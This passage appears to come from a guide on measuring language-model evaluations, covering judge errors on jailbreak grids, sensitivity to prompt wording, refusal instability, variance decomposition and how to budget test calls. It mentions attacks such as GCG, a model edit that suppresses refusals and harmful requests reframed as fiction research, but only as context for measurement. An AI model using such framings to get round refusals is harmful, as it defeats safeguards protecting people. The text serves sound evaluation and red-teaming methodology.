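Human labels show little difference in vulnerability between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look more vulnerable, and OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look more vulnerable. Only the OpenAI Moderation result remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, so OpenAI Moderation clearly produced a false difference and the HarmBench classifier may have.

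Wan and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama 3, 14 of which produced answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. They also found that OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers. The phrase search classed 32 of those answers as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. OpenAI Moderation receives the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

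The cutoff also affected the success rate. One GPT-4o prompt uses a harm scale of 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The cutoff hardly mattered for another prompt, which uses a scale of 0 to 10, because most scores were near one end or the other.

An evaluator can also get the total right while misjudging individual answers. With a cutoff of 3, the 1-to-5 prompt gave 48 successes, the same number as the human labels, but 16 of its 48 were false alarms and it missed 16 real successes. These errors cancel out in an average, but a prompt grid has to show which items and variants failed.

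Some of the disagreements come from different ideas of harm. If a user asks for fake news and the model writes an obviously absurd story, it has complied without producing anything likely to deceive. Wan and colleagues counted such stories as failures for the attacker, but they counted steps towards building a weapon as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. Another tester might reasonably choose otherwise. The labels also come from one person, who couldn't always check claims about unfamiliar subjects. They are useful as a consistent reference, but they don't establish which evaluator is best.

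Large differences held whichever evaluator was used. All eight scored a second attack, which edits the model to suppress refusal, at least 58 points above GCG. A three-point difference between two wordings might not hold under a different evaluator.

### Checking the judge on the grid itself

A judge's published accuracy tells a tester little about a new grid, because its errors may depend on the variant. The measured rate of harmful answers in a column is:

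Measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in both English and French, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers in each. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers in English and 6% in French, the measured compliance rates are 5.5% and 10.2%. The model looks nearly twice as dangerous in French, although it behaved identically in both languages. Matching answers against a list of English refusal phrases would cause this error for any model that refuses in French.

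Checking the judge requires human labels for answers from every variant. In a capability grid, labelling 50 randomly chosen answers per variant means reading 600 answers, which takes about five hours at two a minute. The readers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or the name of the variant. For each column, the tester then reports how many right answers the judge marked wrong and how many wrong answers it marked right.

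Random sampling works badly in a safety grid because harmful answers are rare. If the model complies 2% of the time, 50 answers will contain about one. Reading every answer that the judge marked as harmful, plus a random sample of the others from each variant, works better. Suppose the judge marks 200 of the 6,000 answers as harmful, and readers agree on 150. They also read 40 of the other answers per variant, 480 in all, and find two harmful ones. That suggests the judge missed about 24 harmful answers (2 ÷ 480 × 5,800), so the corrected rate is (150 + 24) ÷ 6,000, or 2.9%.

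The estimate of 24 missed answers is rough, since two cases in 480 are compatible with anything from about 3 to 87. Even if readers find no errors among 40 answers in one column, the judge could still be missing up to 7% there. With a check of this size, readers could detect a judge that fails badly on French or on capital letters, but not a difference of a percentage point or two between variants.

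False alarms distort a worst-case score the most. The best evaluator in the comparison by Wan and colleagues raised 8 false alarms on 992 answers that weren't harmful, a rate of 0.8%. At that rate, if one answer judged harmful is enough to fail a request and the errors are independent, a model that never complied would appear to fail about 38% of requests after 60 answers to each. Clustered errors would fail fewer requests, but a person still has to confirm every answer that fails one.

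The judge should score each answer against the original item, not the reworded prompt. If it is shown a request framed as research for a novel, it may score as harmless an answer that it would otherwise score as harmful, and the test then measures the effect of the wording on the judge as well as on the target. For a harmful request, the judge should decide whether the answer gives the help requested in the original item. For a multiple-choice item, the judge needs the text of the correct option, because its letter changes when the options move.

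In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) show that rewording can affect judges too. They made requests for chains of software actions progressively vaguer while keeping the correct actions the same, and compared six judge models' judgements with those of a rule-based scorer. Agreement fell as the requests became vaguer, and fell 1.5 times faster when the judges couldn't see the correct actions. When they couldn't see them, all six judges, regardless of size, agreed with the scorer only 77% to 82% of the time on the vaguest requests.

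Still, averaged over all the requests, a reference answer lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Detailed scoring criteria raised agreement by up to 6.5 points with one combination of judge and target, but helped less with another and lowered it on that combination's vaguest requests. Asking the judge to reason first made almost no difference. Testers therefore have to try the judge's prompt on their own labelled answers.

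They should also avoid using a target as its own judge. In the experiments by Hua and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it marked its own answers, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. For the other six models, switching between these judges changed the standard deviation by less than 0.2 points. A tester who used only the Gemini judge would have concluded that Gemini was the model most sensitive to wording.

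## Telling the effect of wording from chance

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, however a tester words it. The tester gives it 100 items, each in 12 variants, takes one answer per cell and scores every answer without error. Wording has no effect on this model, but its 12 column scores will still differ, because chance determines how many of the 100 answers in each column are correct.

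The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from its true value. For a pass rate p over n independent answers, it is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

Even if wording has no effect on the model, the expected gap between the best and worst of 12 such scores is much wider than 4 points. Engineers who monitor factory production calculate it with a constant called d2. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* defines d2 as the expected range of N draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants* gives its value for 12 draws as 3.258. The expected gap is therefore 3.258 × 4, or about 13 points.

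The same calculation gives the spread to expect from chance in grids of other sizes, still with 100 items and 80% accuracy:

| Variants | One answer per cell | Five answers per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 12 | 13.0 points | 5.8 points |

These figures are the most that chance should produce on average, because they assume that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always gets 70 of the questions right, always gets 10 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 20. It still averages 80%, but only the results for those 20 questions can change from one column to the next. The standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the expected spread over 12 variants falls to about 7. A tester with one answer per cell can't tell which of these two models they have.

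In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), a study of compressed models, changing the template moved scores on 50 MMLU questions by 2 to 10 points. One of the models answered about 29% of the questions correctly, which gives a standard error of 6.4 points, so two equivalent templates could easily differ by 7. The study therefore warns that apparent changes in which template scored best may be due to chance.

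### Item difficulty, wording and chance

A tester can learn more by splitting the variance of the results, which is their average squared distance from the mean. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Let pᵢ be the share of item i's variants that passed, and let m be the average of pᵢ over all items.

Difficulty part = average of (pᵢ − m)²

Within-item part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The difficulty part, the average of pᵢ² minus m², is large when some items are much harder than others. The within-item part, m minus the average of pᵢ², is large when the same item passes in some cells and fails in others. The two parts add up to m − m², or m(1 − m), which is the whole variance of any set of passes and fails with pass rate m.

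In the invented grid with three questions and four wordings, the pass rates were 1, 0.75 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75. The total variance is 0.188. Differences in difficulty between questions account for 0.042 of it, and variation within questions accounts for the other 0.146, or about 78%.

Each cell had only one answer, so this 78% may include chance variation as well as any effect of wording. Consider again the model with an 80% chance of answering correctly on every question in every wording. Its questions are all equally hard and wording has no effect on it, but a grid with 12 variants and one answer per cell would still put about 92% of the variance within items. The other 8% would come from chance differences between items. Labelling the within-item part "sensitivity to wording" would make this model seem extremely fragile.

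Repeats solve the problem because nothing changes between them except chance. Here are two items in four wordings, with five answers per cell:

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 20 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 20 |

With one answer per cell, both items would probably have shown a mixture of passes and fails. Five answers per cell show that item A's result depends on the wording, while item B seems to pass or fail by chance in any wording.

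The calculation for a whole grid follows the same logic. If a cell has k passes in R repeats, the variance due to chance in that cell is estimated by:

Chance part = k(R − k) ÷ (R(R − 1))

An average of R answers still contains some luck, so the tester subtracts it from the variance of the pass rates across wordings:

Wording part = variance of the cells' pass rates − chance part ÷ R

For item B, the chance part is 0.30 in every cell, so chance alone should give the pass rates a variance of 0.30 ÷ 5 = 0.06. Their actual variance is 0.013, so there is no sign of a wording effect. For item A, the chance part is zero and the variance across wordings is 0.33. Four cells are too few to conclude much from about one item, but the averages over 100 items are informative.

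*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the wording part further, using a statistical model with separate terms for the item, the variant, the combination of item and variant, and the repeat. The variant term covers wordings that are worse for items in general, which widen the spread. The combination term covers wordings that are bad for particular items, which can lower the worst-case score even when every wording has the same overall score.

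In real data, either wording or chance can have the larger effect. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction, and repeated 300 of the requests ten times each. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across identical requests and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so wording clearly mattered more than chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the balance depended on what was measured. For the originality of ideas, the prompt explained 36% of the variance and chance within a model explained 11%. For fluency, the number of ideas a model produces, chance explained 34%. The prompts in that study used different strategies and weren't meant to be equivalent.

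### Comparing two wordings on the same items

Often a tester wants to know whether one particular wording, such as the version with typos, does worse than the original. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 items in the original wording and 74 with typos, with one answer per cell. The results for individual items are:

| | Passes with typos | Fails with typos |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the original** | 73 | 7 |
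| **Fails in the original** | 1 | 19 |

Both columns contain the same 100 items, so a hard item lowers both scores and has no effect on the gap. The tester can therefore use a paired comparison, which subtracts one result from the other for each item and calculates the standard error of the mean difference. Here it is 2.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the loss of 0.6 to 11.4 points. If the tester treated the columns as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 5.9 points and the 6-point gap would look like chance.

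The interval excludes zero, but only eight items changed, and its formula is unreliable with so few. The exact McNemar test uses only those eight. If typos made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Eight tosses split 7 to 1 or more unevenly about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which compares the success of robot-control models on original and paraphrased instructions, uses this test and treats it as more reliable than the interval when few pairs change.

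If the grid has repeats, the tester averages the five answers in each cell before subtracting. The difference for an item can then be any multiple of 0.2, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 differences divided by √100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". The same arithmetic applies to two wordings given to one model.

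Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing and repeats can help. If two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can only detect differences of at least 11 points. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that the noise left after pairing usually comes more from variation in the models' answers than from the choice of questions, which is why repeats help so much.

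Pairing only detects a net change, because gains on some items cancel out losses on others in the average. To find out whether the changes on individual items come from the wording or from chance, the tester needs to run each wording of each item several times.

**Grouping by item.** The ordinary formula for the standard error can give a figure that is far too small if a tester treats all 6,000 answers as coming from separate questions. At 80% accuracy it gives 0.5 points. But if the model either always passes or always fails each item, its 60 answers to an item contain no more information than one, and the true standard error is 4 points. For a real grid, the correct figure lies between 0.5 and 4 points.

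Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has almost the same structure as a prompt grid, with 250 school maths questions, each in ten languages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and a formula that groups the translations of each question gave 1.62. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the grouped standard error was three times the ordinary one.

The simplest remedy is to average each item's 60 answers and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. For summaries without a simple formula, such as the worst-case score, the tester can use a bootstrap. A program draws 100 items at random from the grid, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the summary. After a few thousand rounds, the variation in the results indicates the uncertainty. Each draw has to keep all of an item's answers together, which is why *A Calibrated Instrument for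 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Testers who use lm-evaluation-harness can do paired and grouped analysis with *evalci* (2026), a Python library that reads its output.

These standard errors allow for chance in the choice of questions, as they should when the claim is about questions of this kind in general. Wang points out that a tester who cares only about these particular questions needs to allow only for variation in the answers.

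**Temperature.** Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, such as by setting it to zero. Consider true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it passes every question on which its chance was above 50% and fails the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. In a grid, a typo that lowers the chance of a right answer from 51% to 49% would turn a question the model always passes into one it always fails, even though users would hardly notice the typo's effect at a normal temperature.

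**Several comparisons at once.** The standing grid compares 11 new wordings with the original. If none of them has any effect and the tester uses a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, though somewhat lower in practice because all 11 comparisons share a baseline. The tester can deal with this using Holm's correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest. The strongest must pass a threshold of 5% ÷ 11, the next 5% ÷ 10 and so on, and the tester stops at the first that fails. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about their ranking needed both pairing and a correction of this kind.

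**Controls.** The second copy of the original wording also provides a check on these calculations, even with a biased judge. Two sets of answers to the same prompts from the same model have an expected difference of zero, so any difference between them is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) gives this explanation and reports a difference of −0.05 over 220 prompts, with a confidence interval that included zero.

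A tester needs a stronger control to claim that a specific kind of change, such as making a patient sound uncertain in a medical question, alters a model's answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests such changes first against repeated answers to the unchanged prompt and then against harmless paraphrases. Some effects were larger than chance variation but no larger than those of ordinary rewording. These results are evidence that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that the specific change matters.

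Chance can also hide a wording effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much paraphrasing the instructions reduces the consistency of a judge model's verdicts. If the verdicts already vary often under identical instructions, paraphrasing can reduce their consistency only slightly, so the measured sensitivity to paraphrase shrinks towards zero. Random answers tend to widen the spread between columns and also make a real effect harder to detect.

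### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench around the split between item difficulty and within-item change. It makes 15 kinds of change to a prompt, in four groups:

- word-level changes, which are typos, missing function words, merged or split words, and two kinds of extra spacing;
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt;
- additions, such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
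- paraphrases by GPT-4o, which change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything the model likes.

They checked whether the four riskiest word-level changes preserved meaning. Three experts read 35 examples for each pairing of a benchmark with a kind of change. GPT-5 judged 100 examples for each pairing, or 2,400 in all, and found five in which the question had lost information needed for the answer, for instance because the change had damaged the phrase "greater than". GPT-5's judgements matched the experts' in 94% of cases. The experts also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

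The table shows the loss in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. A minus sign means that accuracy rose.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase (new sentence structure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
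| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 | −1.8 |

Typos hurt every model, while paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. However, the default settings give each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, a much higher rate than most people's. The test therefore compares very careless typing with careful paraphrasing, and doesn't show that a single typo matters more than a paraphrase.

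The headline fall of up to about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy halved from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt was put in quotation marks. With worked examples in the prompt, the same quotation marks lowered it from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below what guessing would achieve on most multiple-choice tests. Since the harness accepted only answers inside a special tag, many of the failures may be missing tags rather than wrong choices. Similarly, on HumanEval, models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then wouldn't run.

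When Romanou and colleagues applied two kinds of change in sequence to Qwen 3 8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, much more than either change alone. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points from three word-level changes, and still lost 2.4 when asked to reason step by step.

The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that is within items. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance was within items, while on the other four benchmarks most came from item difficulty.

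With only one answer per cell, the score includes random variation, so Romanou and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The size of the overestimate depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, where random variation should be small but not absent. Romanou and colleagues also note that a harsher set of changes would automatically raise the score, so it can be used to rank models tested with the same changes but not to compare results from different grids.

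Their confidence intervals, which come from resampling the six benchmarks, address a different uncertainty. They indicate how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks. The interval for the loss to the most damaging paraphrase is 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5 and 0 to 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but that figure includes cases where only two neighbours swapped places, which leaves the rank correlation at 0.94. Such a swap can happen by chance when two models score nearly the same on a small benchmark. The average correlations are more informative. They ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation down to 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, so padding did reorder the models substantially.

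### Refusals that change when the wording doesn't

Safety tests need repeats just as much. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The wording of each request stayed the same across 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

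A request "flips" if its label differs in at least one run. The last column below covers all 20 settings, and each of the others covers five seeds at one temperature.

| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1.0 | Flips over all 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

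If Larsen had collected one answer to each of five paraphrases instead of using five seeds, a reader might easily have blamed the paraphrases for flips like those in the middle column.

The figures also depend on the judge, which was Claude 3.5 Haiku. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge instead, the share of requests to Llama 3.1 8B that flipped rose from 27.3% to 32%. Some flips come from the judge rather than the target. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, yet Haiku labelled nine of those sets inconsistently.

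Many flips are also between refusal and partial compliance. With three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance), an average of 24.9% of requests flipped across the four models. That fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

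Flips between runs affect an average less than a worst-case score. Llama 3.1 8B's single answers matched the majority of five answers 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0 and 98.7% of the time at temperature zero. Both figures are slightly high because the single answer is one of the five. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran tests at temperature zero and found that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. The changes almost cancelled out, and the study's main measure shifted by at most one percentage point. They don't cancel in a worst-case score, because one new failure is enough to fail an item and one new pass rarely reverses that.

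### A grid with four answers per wording

A small project in 2026 varied the prompts in alignment tests, which measure tendencies such as dishonesty rather than ability. It covered 14 models and three tests, one each for honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each original prompt, with changes ranging from format to sentiment. The team sampled 20 answers to each original prompt and four to each variation.

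The results were mostly inconclusive. The team had expected larger models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but neither pattern appeared. The same variation often pushed different models in different directions.

This is unsurprising because the grid was small. To make the repeats feasible, the team used only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. With two prompts and four answers to each, a variation's score is based on only eight answers. If a model behaves badly half the time, the standard error is 18 percentage points for the variation and 8 for the original. Even if all the answers were independent, the two scores would have to differ by about 38 points to be distinguishable from chance. Many models scored close to 0 or 1, where scores vary less by chance but have little room to move in one direction.

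There were also 1,092 comparisons (14 models, 26 variations and three tests), so a 5% threshold would produce about 55 false alarms if wording had no effect. The clearest result was that phrasing a request hypothetically made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. The team acknowledged that this was one combination among many and that the link with capability came largely from a few weak Llama models.

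The team could still use the repeats for a more general check, comparing the size of the changes between wordings with the variation between repeated answers to the original prompt. In the sycophancy test, nearly all models changed more with rewording than with repetition. Most did in the other two tests, though less clearly. The comparison is fair only if both sides average the same number of answers, because an average of four varies more than an average of 20. The grid gave some evidence that wording matters, but it was too small to identify which wordings matter for which model.

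## Dividing a fixed number of calls among items, variants and repeats

The 14-model project collected 208 answers per model to reworded versions of two honesty prompts. With the same number of answers, the team could have tested 52 prompts in four wordings each, covering fewer variations but getting 52 answers to each instead of eight.

### The planning formula

The precision of an average score depends on how the tester divides the answers, as well as on how many there are. For N items, each in the same V variants, with R repeats per cell:

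Variance of the mean = item part ÷ N + variant part ÷ V + interaction part ÷ (N × V) + chance part ÷ (N × V × R)

The standard error is the square root of this. The four parts come, in order, from differences in difficulty between items, wordings that are worse in general, wordings that are worse only for particular items, and variation between repeats.

The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that psychologists developed for tests of people. It treats the items and variants as random samples from populations of questions and wordings.

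Suppose a tester can make 1,200 calls, and the variance in results is 0.10 from items, 0.002 from variants, 0.03 from their interaction and 0.04 from chance. The total is 0.172, which is the variance for a model that passes about 78% of the time. The square root of the variant part is about 0.045, so the true scores of different wordings have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

The table shows four ways to divide the 1,200 calls. The three middle columns give the terms of the formula, multiplied by 10,000 to make them readable.

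| Division | Item term | Variant term | Interaction and chance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 variant, 12 repeats | 10.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 5.8 points |
| 1,200 items, 1 variant, 1 repeat | 0.8 | 20.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 points |
| 100 items, 12 variants, 1 repeat | 10.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 3.5 points |
| 300 items, 4 variants, 1 repeat | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 points |

Repeating one prompt 12 times is the worst choice because repeats reduce only the chance term, which was already small. Using 1,200 different items almost removes the item term, but every answer still comes from the same wording. If that wording scores 4.5 points below the average wording, adding more items won't correct the error. With 12 variants and 100 items, the main problem is the small sample of questions. The last division does best because it keeps both large terms fairly low.

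With one answer per cell, the best number of variants is:

V = √(number of calls × variant part ÷ item part) = √(1,200 × 0.002 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 4.9

Testing 240 items with five variants each gives practically the same standard error as testing 300 items with four variants each, so the tester doesn't have to use the exact optimum.

The standing grid of 6,000 answers does badly by this standard. Running each prompt five times instead of once takes 4,800 more calls and lowers the standard error of the mean only from 3.50 to 3.46 points. If the tester used the 6,000 calls on 500 items in 12 variants, with one answer each, the standard error would be 1.9 points. Repeats are still needed to tell wording effects from chance, but a tester who mainly wants the mean can repeat a small part of the grid and use the remaining calls on new items.

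If the tester cares only about these 100 items, the item term disappears, and 12 variants with one answer each give a standard error of 1.5 points. Adding variants would then reduce the error most. Much of the item term also cancels in a paired comparison of two models.

### Giving different items different wordings

A tester can reduce the standard error further by giving different items different variants. Suppose the tester has 1,200 items and 12 wordings, and gives each item one wording in rotation, so that each wording is used for 100 items. The average then covers all 1,200 items and all 12 wordings, and its standard error falls to 1.8 points. With 300 items, each in four of the 12 wordings, the standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 when all 300 items use the same four.

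Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out this kind of rotation for judge models, some of which are consistently more lenient than others. With five judge calls per question, a tester could have all five judges score one answer, or collect five answers and have a different judge score each. Both methods cancel out the judges' average leniency, but the second also averages over five answers. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for the same number of judge calls, rotation never gives a higher variance than using all the judges on every answer or picking a judge at random for each.

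They tested this with five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, using the full panel of judges' ranking as the reference. With five calls per question, a single judge put a different model first than the reference did in 51% of resampled runs. Random judges did so in 33%, all five judges on each answer in 27%, and rotation in 20%. The comparison counts only judge calls. Rotation needs five times as many answers from the target as having all five judges score each one, so it is less attractive if those answers are expensive.

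Rotation cancels the average effect of each judge or wording, but not a judge's severity towards one question or a wording that confuses the model on one item. It is also a poor way to compare wordings, because in the rotated grid of 1,200 items, each wording's score comes from a different set of 100 items and has a standard error of about 4 points.

### Worst-case scores need complete rows

The divisions that best estimate the mean can give a badly wrong worst-case score. Suppose 10% of items have exactly one wording out of 12 that always makes the model fail. The true worst-case score is 90%. A tester who tries four of the 12 wordings on each item will find only about a third of these failures and report about 97%. Testing more items won't correct this, because the error comes from the eight untried wordings. A tester who gives each item one wording can't calculate a worst-case score.

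So the tester has to run every variant of each item and accept fewer items. If the bad wording makes the model fail only half the time, one answer per cell misses half of the failures, and the reported score is 95%. Five answers per cell would catch 97% of the failures. But 12 variants with five repeats use 60 calls per item, so 1,200 calls would cover only 20 items, and the standard error would be nearly 7 points.

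One compromise is to run 80 items in all 12 wordings, which takes 960 calls, and keep 240 for repeats. The tester uses some of these to rerun the cells that failed, to see whether they fail regularly, and the rest to rerun a random sample of the cells that passed. Failures in that sample help show how many failures the single calls missed.

### Finding the components with a pilot

A tester doesn't know the four components in advance. The usual solution in generalizability theory has two stages, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls a G-study and a D-study. The G-study is a pilot that estimates the components. The D-study puts those estimates into the planning formula to predict the precision of other designs before anyone runs them.

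For example, a pilot with 30 items, eight variants and two repeats takes 480 calls. The tester first calculates the pass rate of each cell, the average for each item, the score for each variant and the overall mean. The residual of a cell is what remains after removing the effects of its item and its variant:

Residual = cell's pass rate − item's average − variant's score + overall mean

Let Q be the sum of the squared residuals, divided by (N − 1)(V − 1). The chance part comes from the repeats, using the formula k(R − k) ÷ (R(R − 1)) from the previous section, averaged over all cells. The other three parts are:

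Interaction part = Q − chance part ÷ R

Variant part = variance of the variants' scores − Q ÷ N

Item part = variance of the items' averages − Q ÷ V

The pilot needs at least two answers per cell because, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, interaction and chance can't be separated without repeats.

The variant part is the hardest to estimate. With eight variants, its true value could plausibly be about 0.4 to 4 times the estimate. The best number of variants depends on the square root of the variant part, so an error of that size changes that number by at most a factor of about two. The tester can keep the pilot's answers in the final grid if nothing in the set-up changes.

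### Total evaluation error

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies this approach to several AI tests under the name "total evaluation error". It adds judges and temperature to the sources of variation. Messing reports that a small pilot led to the same general design advice as a full run 4.5 times larger.

Messing's safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, which also funded his work. He took 36 of its prompts, had four models answer each one once, and dropped three refusals, which left 141 items. Three judge models decided whether each answer was safe. He used five wordings of the judges' instructions and three temperature settings, and ran every combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 judgements.

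About 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Wording accounted for about 4% in the April 2026 version of the paper and under 0.5% in a later one. The judges marked 94% of the answers as safe and were unanimous on most items, so the disagreement was concentrated in a few borderline cases. The percentages also depend on the statistical model. When Messing used a logistic model, which suits rare outcomes better, the share from judges' disagreement rose from 44% to 87%.

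He then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs and plotted it against the number of calls each would need. The usual design has one judge, one wording and one judgement per item. Using three judges and three wordings would take nine times as many calls and cut the standard error by 49%. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats would take 120 times as many calls as the usual design and reduce the error by only another 3%. The curve flattened after about 1,000 calls. With the same number of calls as the usual design, a design with fewer items and more judges had a 9% lower standard error.

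These results help in deciding how to score a safety test, but they are little evidence of whether a model's refusals survive rewording, because the targets' answers stayed the same throughout and only the judges saw different wordings. The finding that wording hardly matters applies to the judging, so it doesn't justify cutting the variants from a red-team grid.

The MMLU example does vary the prompt given to the target. Messing simulated three ways to use the same budget on a pool of 200 questions. Two used a single wording, one with three repeats and the other with one answer, and the third followed the planning formula. Both single-wording strategies stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions. The planned design then added wordings and ended with about half the error. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score at least 98% of the time, so they were a little too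 wide. The intervals from the single-wording strategies contained it only 91% to 93% of the time.

More data can make the usual intervals less reliable. Messing had judge models score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. With 2,000 matches, one judge and one wording, the 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. The additional matches narrowed the interval, but it was still centred on the result from that one judge and wording.

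Repeats give the same false sense of precision. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that work through a command line, publishes intervals based on reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in its ranking. When Messing also accounted for uncertainty from the choice of tasks and agent software, none of the pairs remained separate.

### Choosing the configuration that scores best

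If a score depends on the wording and the judge, a developer can try several combinations and publish the best result. With K attempts, the expected gain is the standard deviation of the scores across combinations multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.63 for 12 attempts. The variant part of 0.002 used above gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a developer who tried 12 wordings and reported the best could expect to gain about 7 points (1.63 × 4.5) without improving the model.

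Messing estimated this gain for Chatbot Arena in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. He set K to 27 because Singh and colleagues had found that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 in the Arena before publishing the best one.

| Scoring method | Gain on 4,676 matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one wording | 56 | 41 |
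| Three judge models, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

Using three judges with one wording, or one judge with five wordings, lowered the gain on the 4,676 matches to 46, about the same as for human votes. The last column is more important for a large ranking. As votes accumulate, luck in the choice of matches and voters fades, but the effect of using one judge and one wording doesn't. (The last column is a projection, and it assumes that the 27 versions are equally good.)

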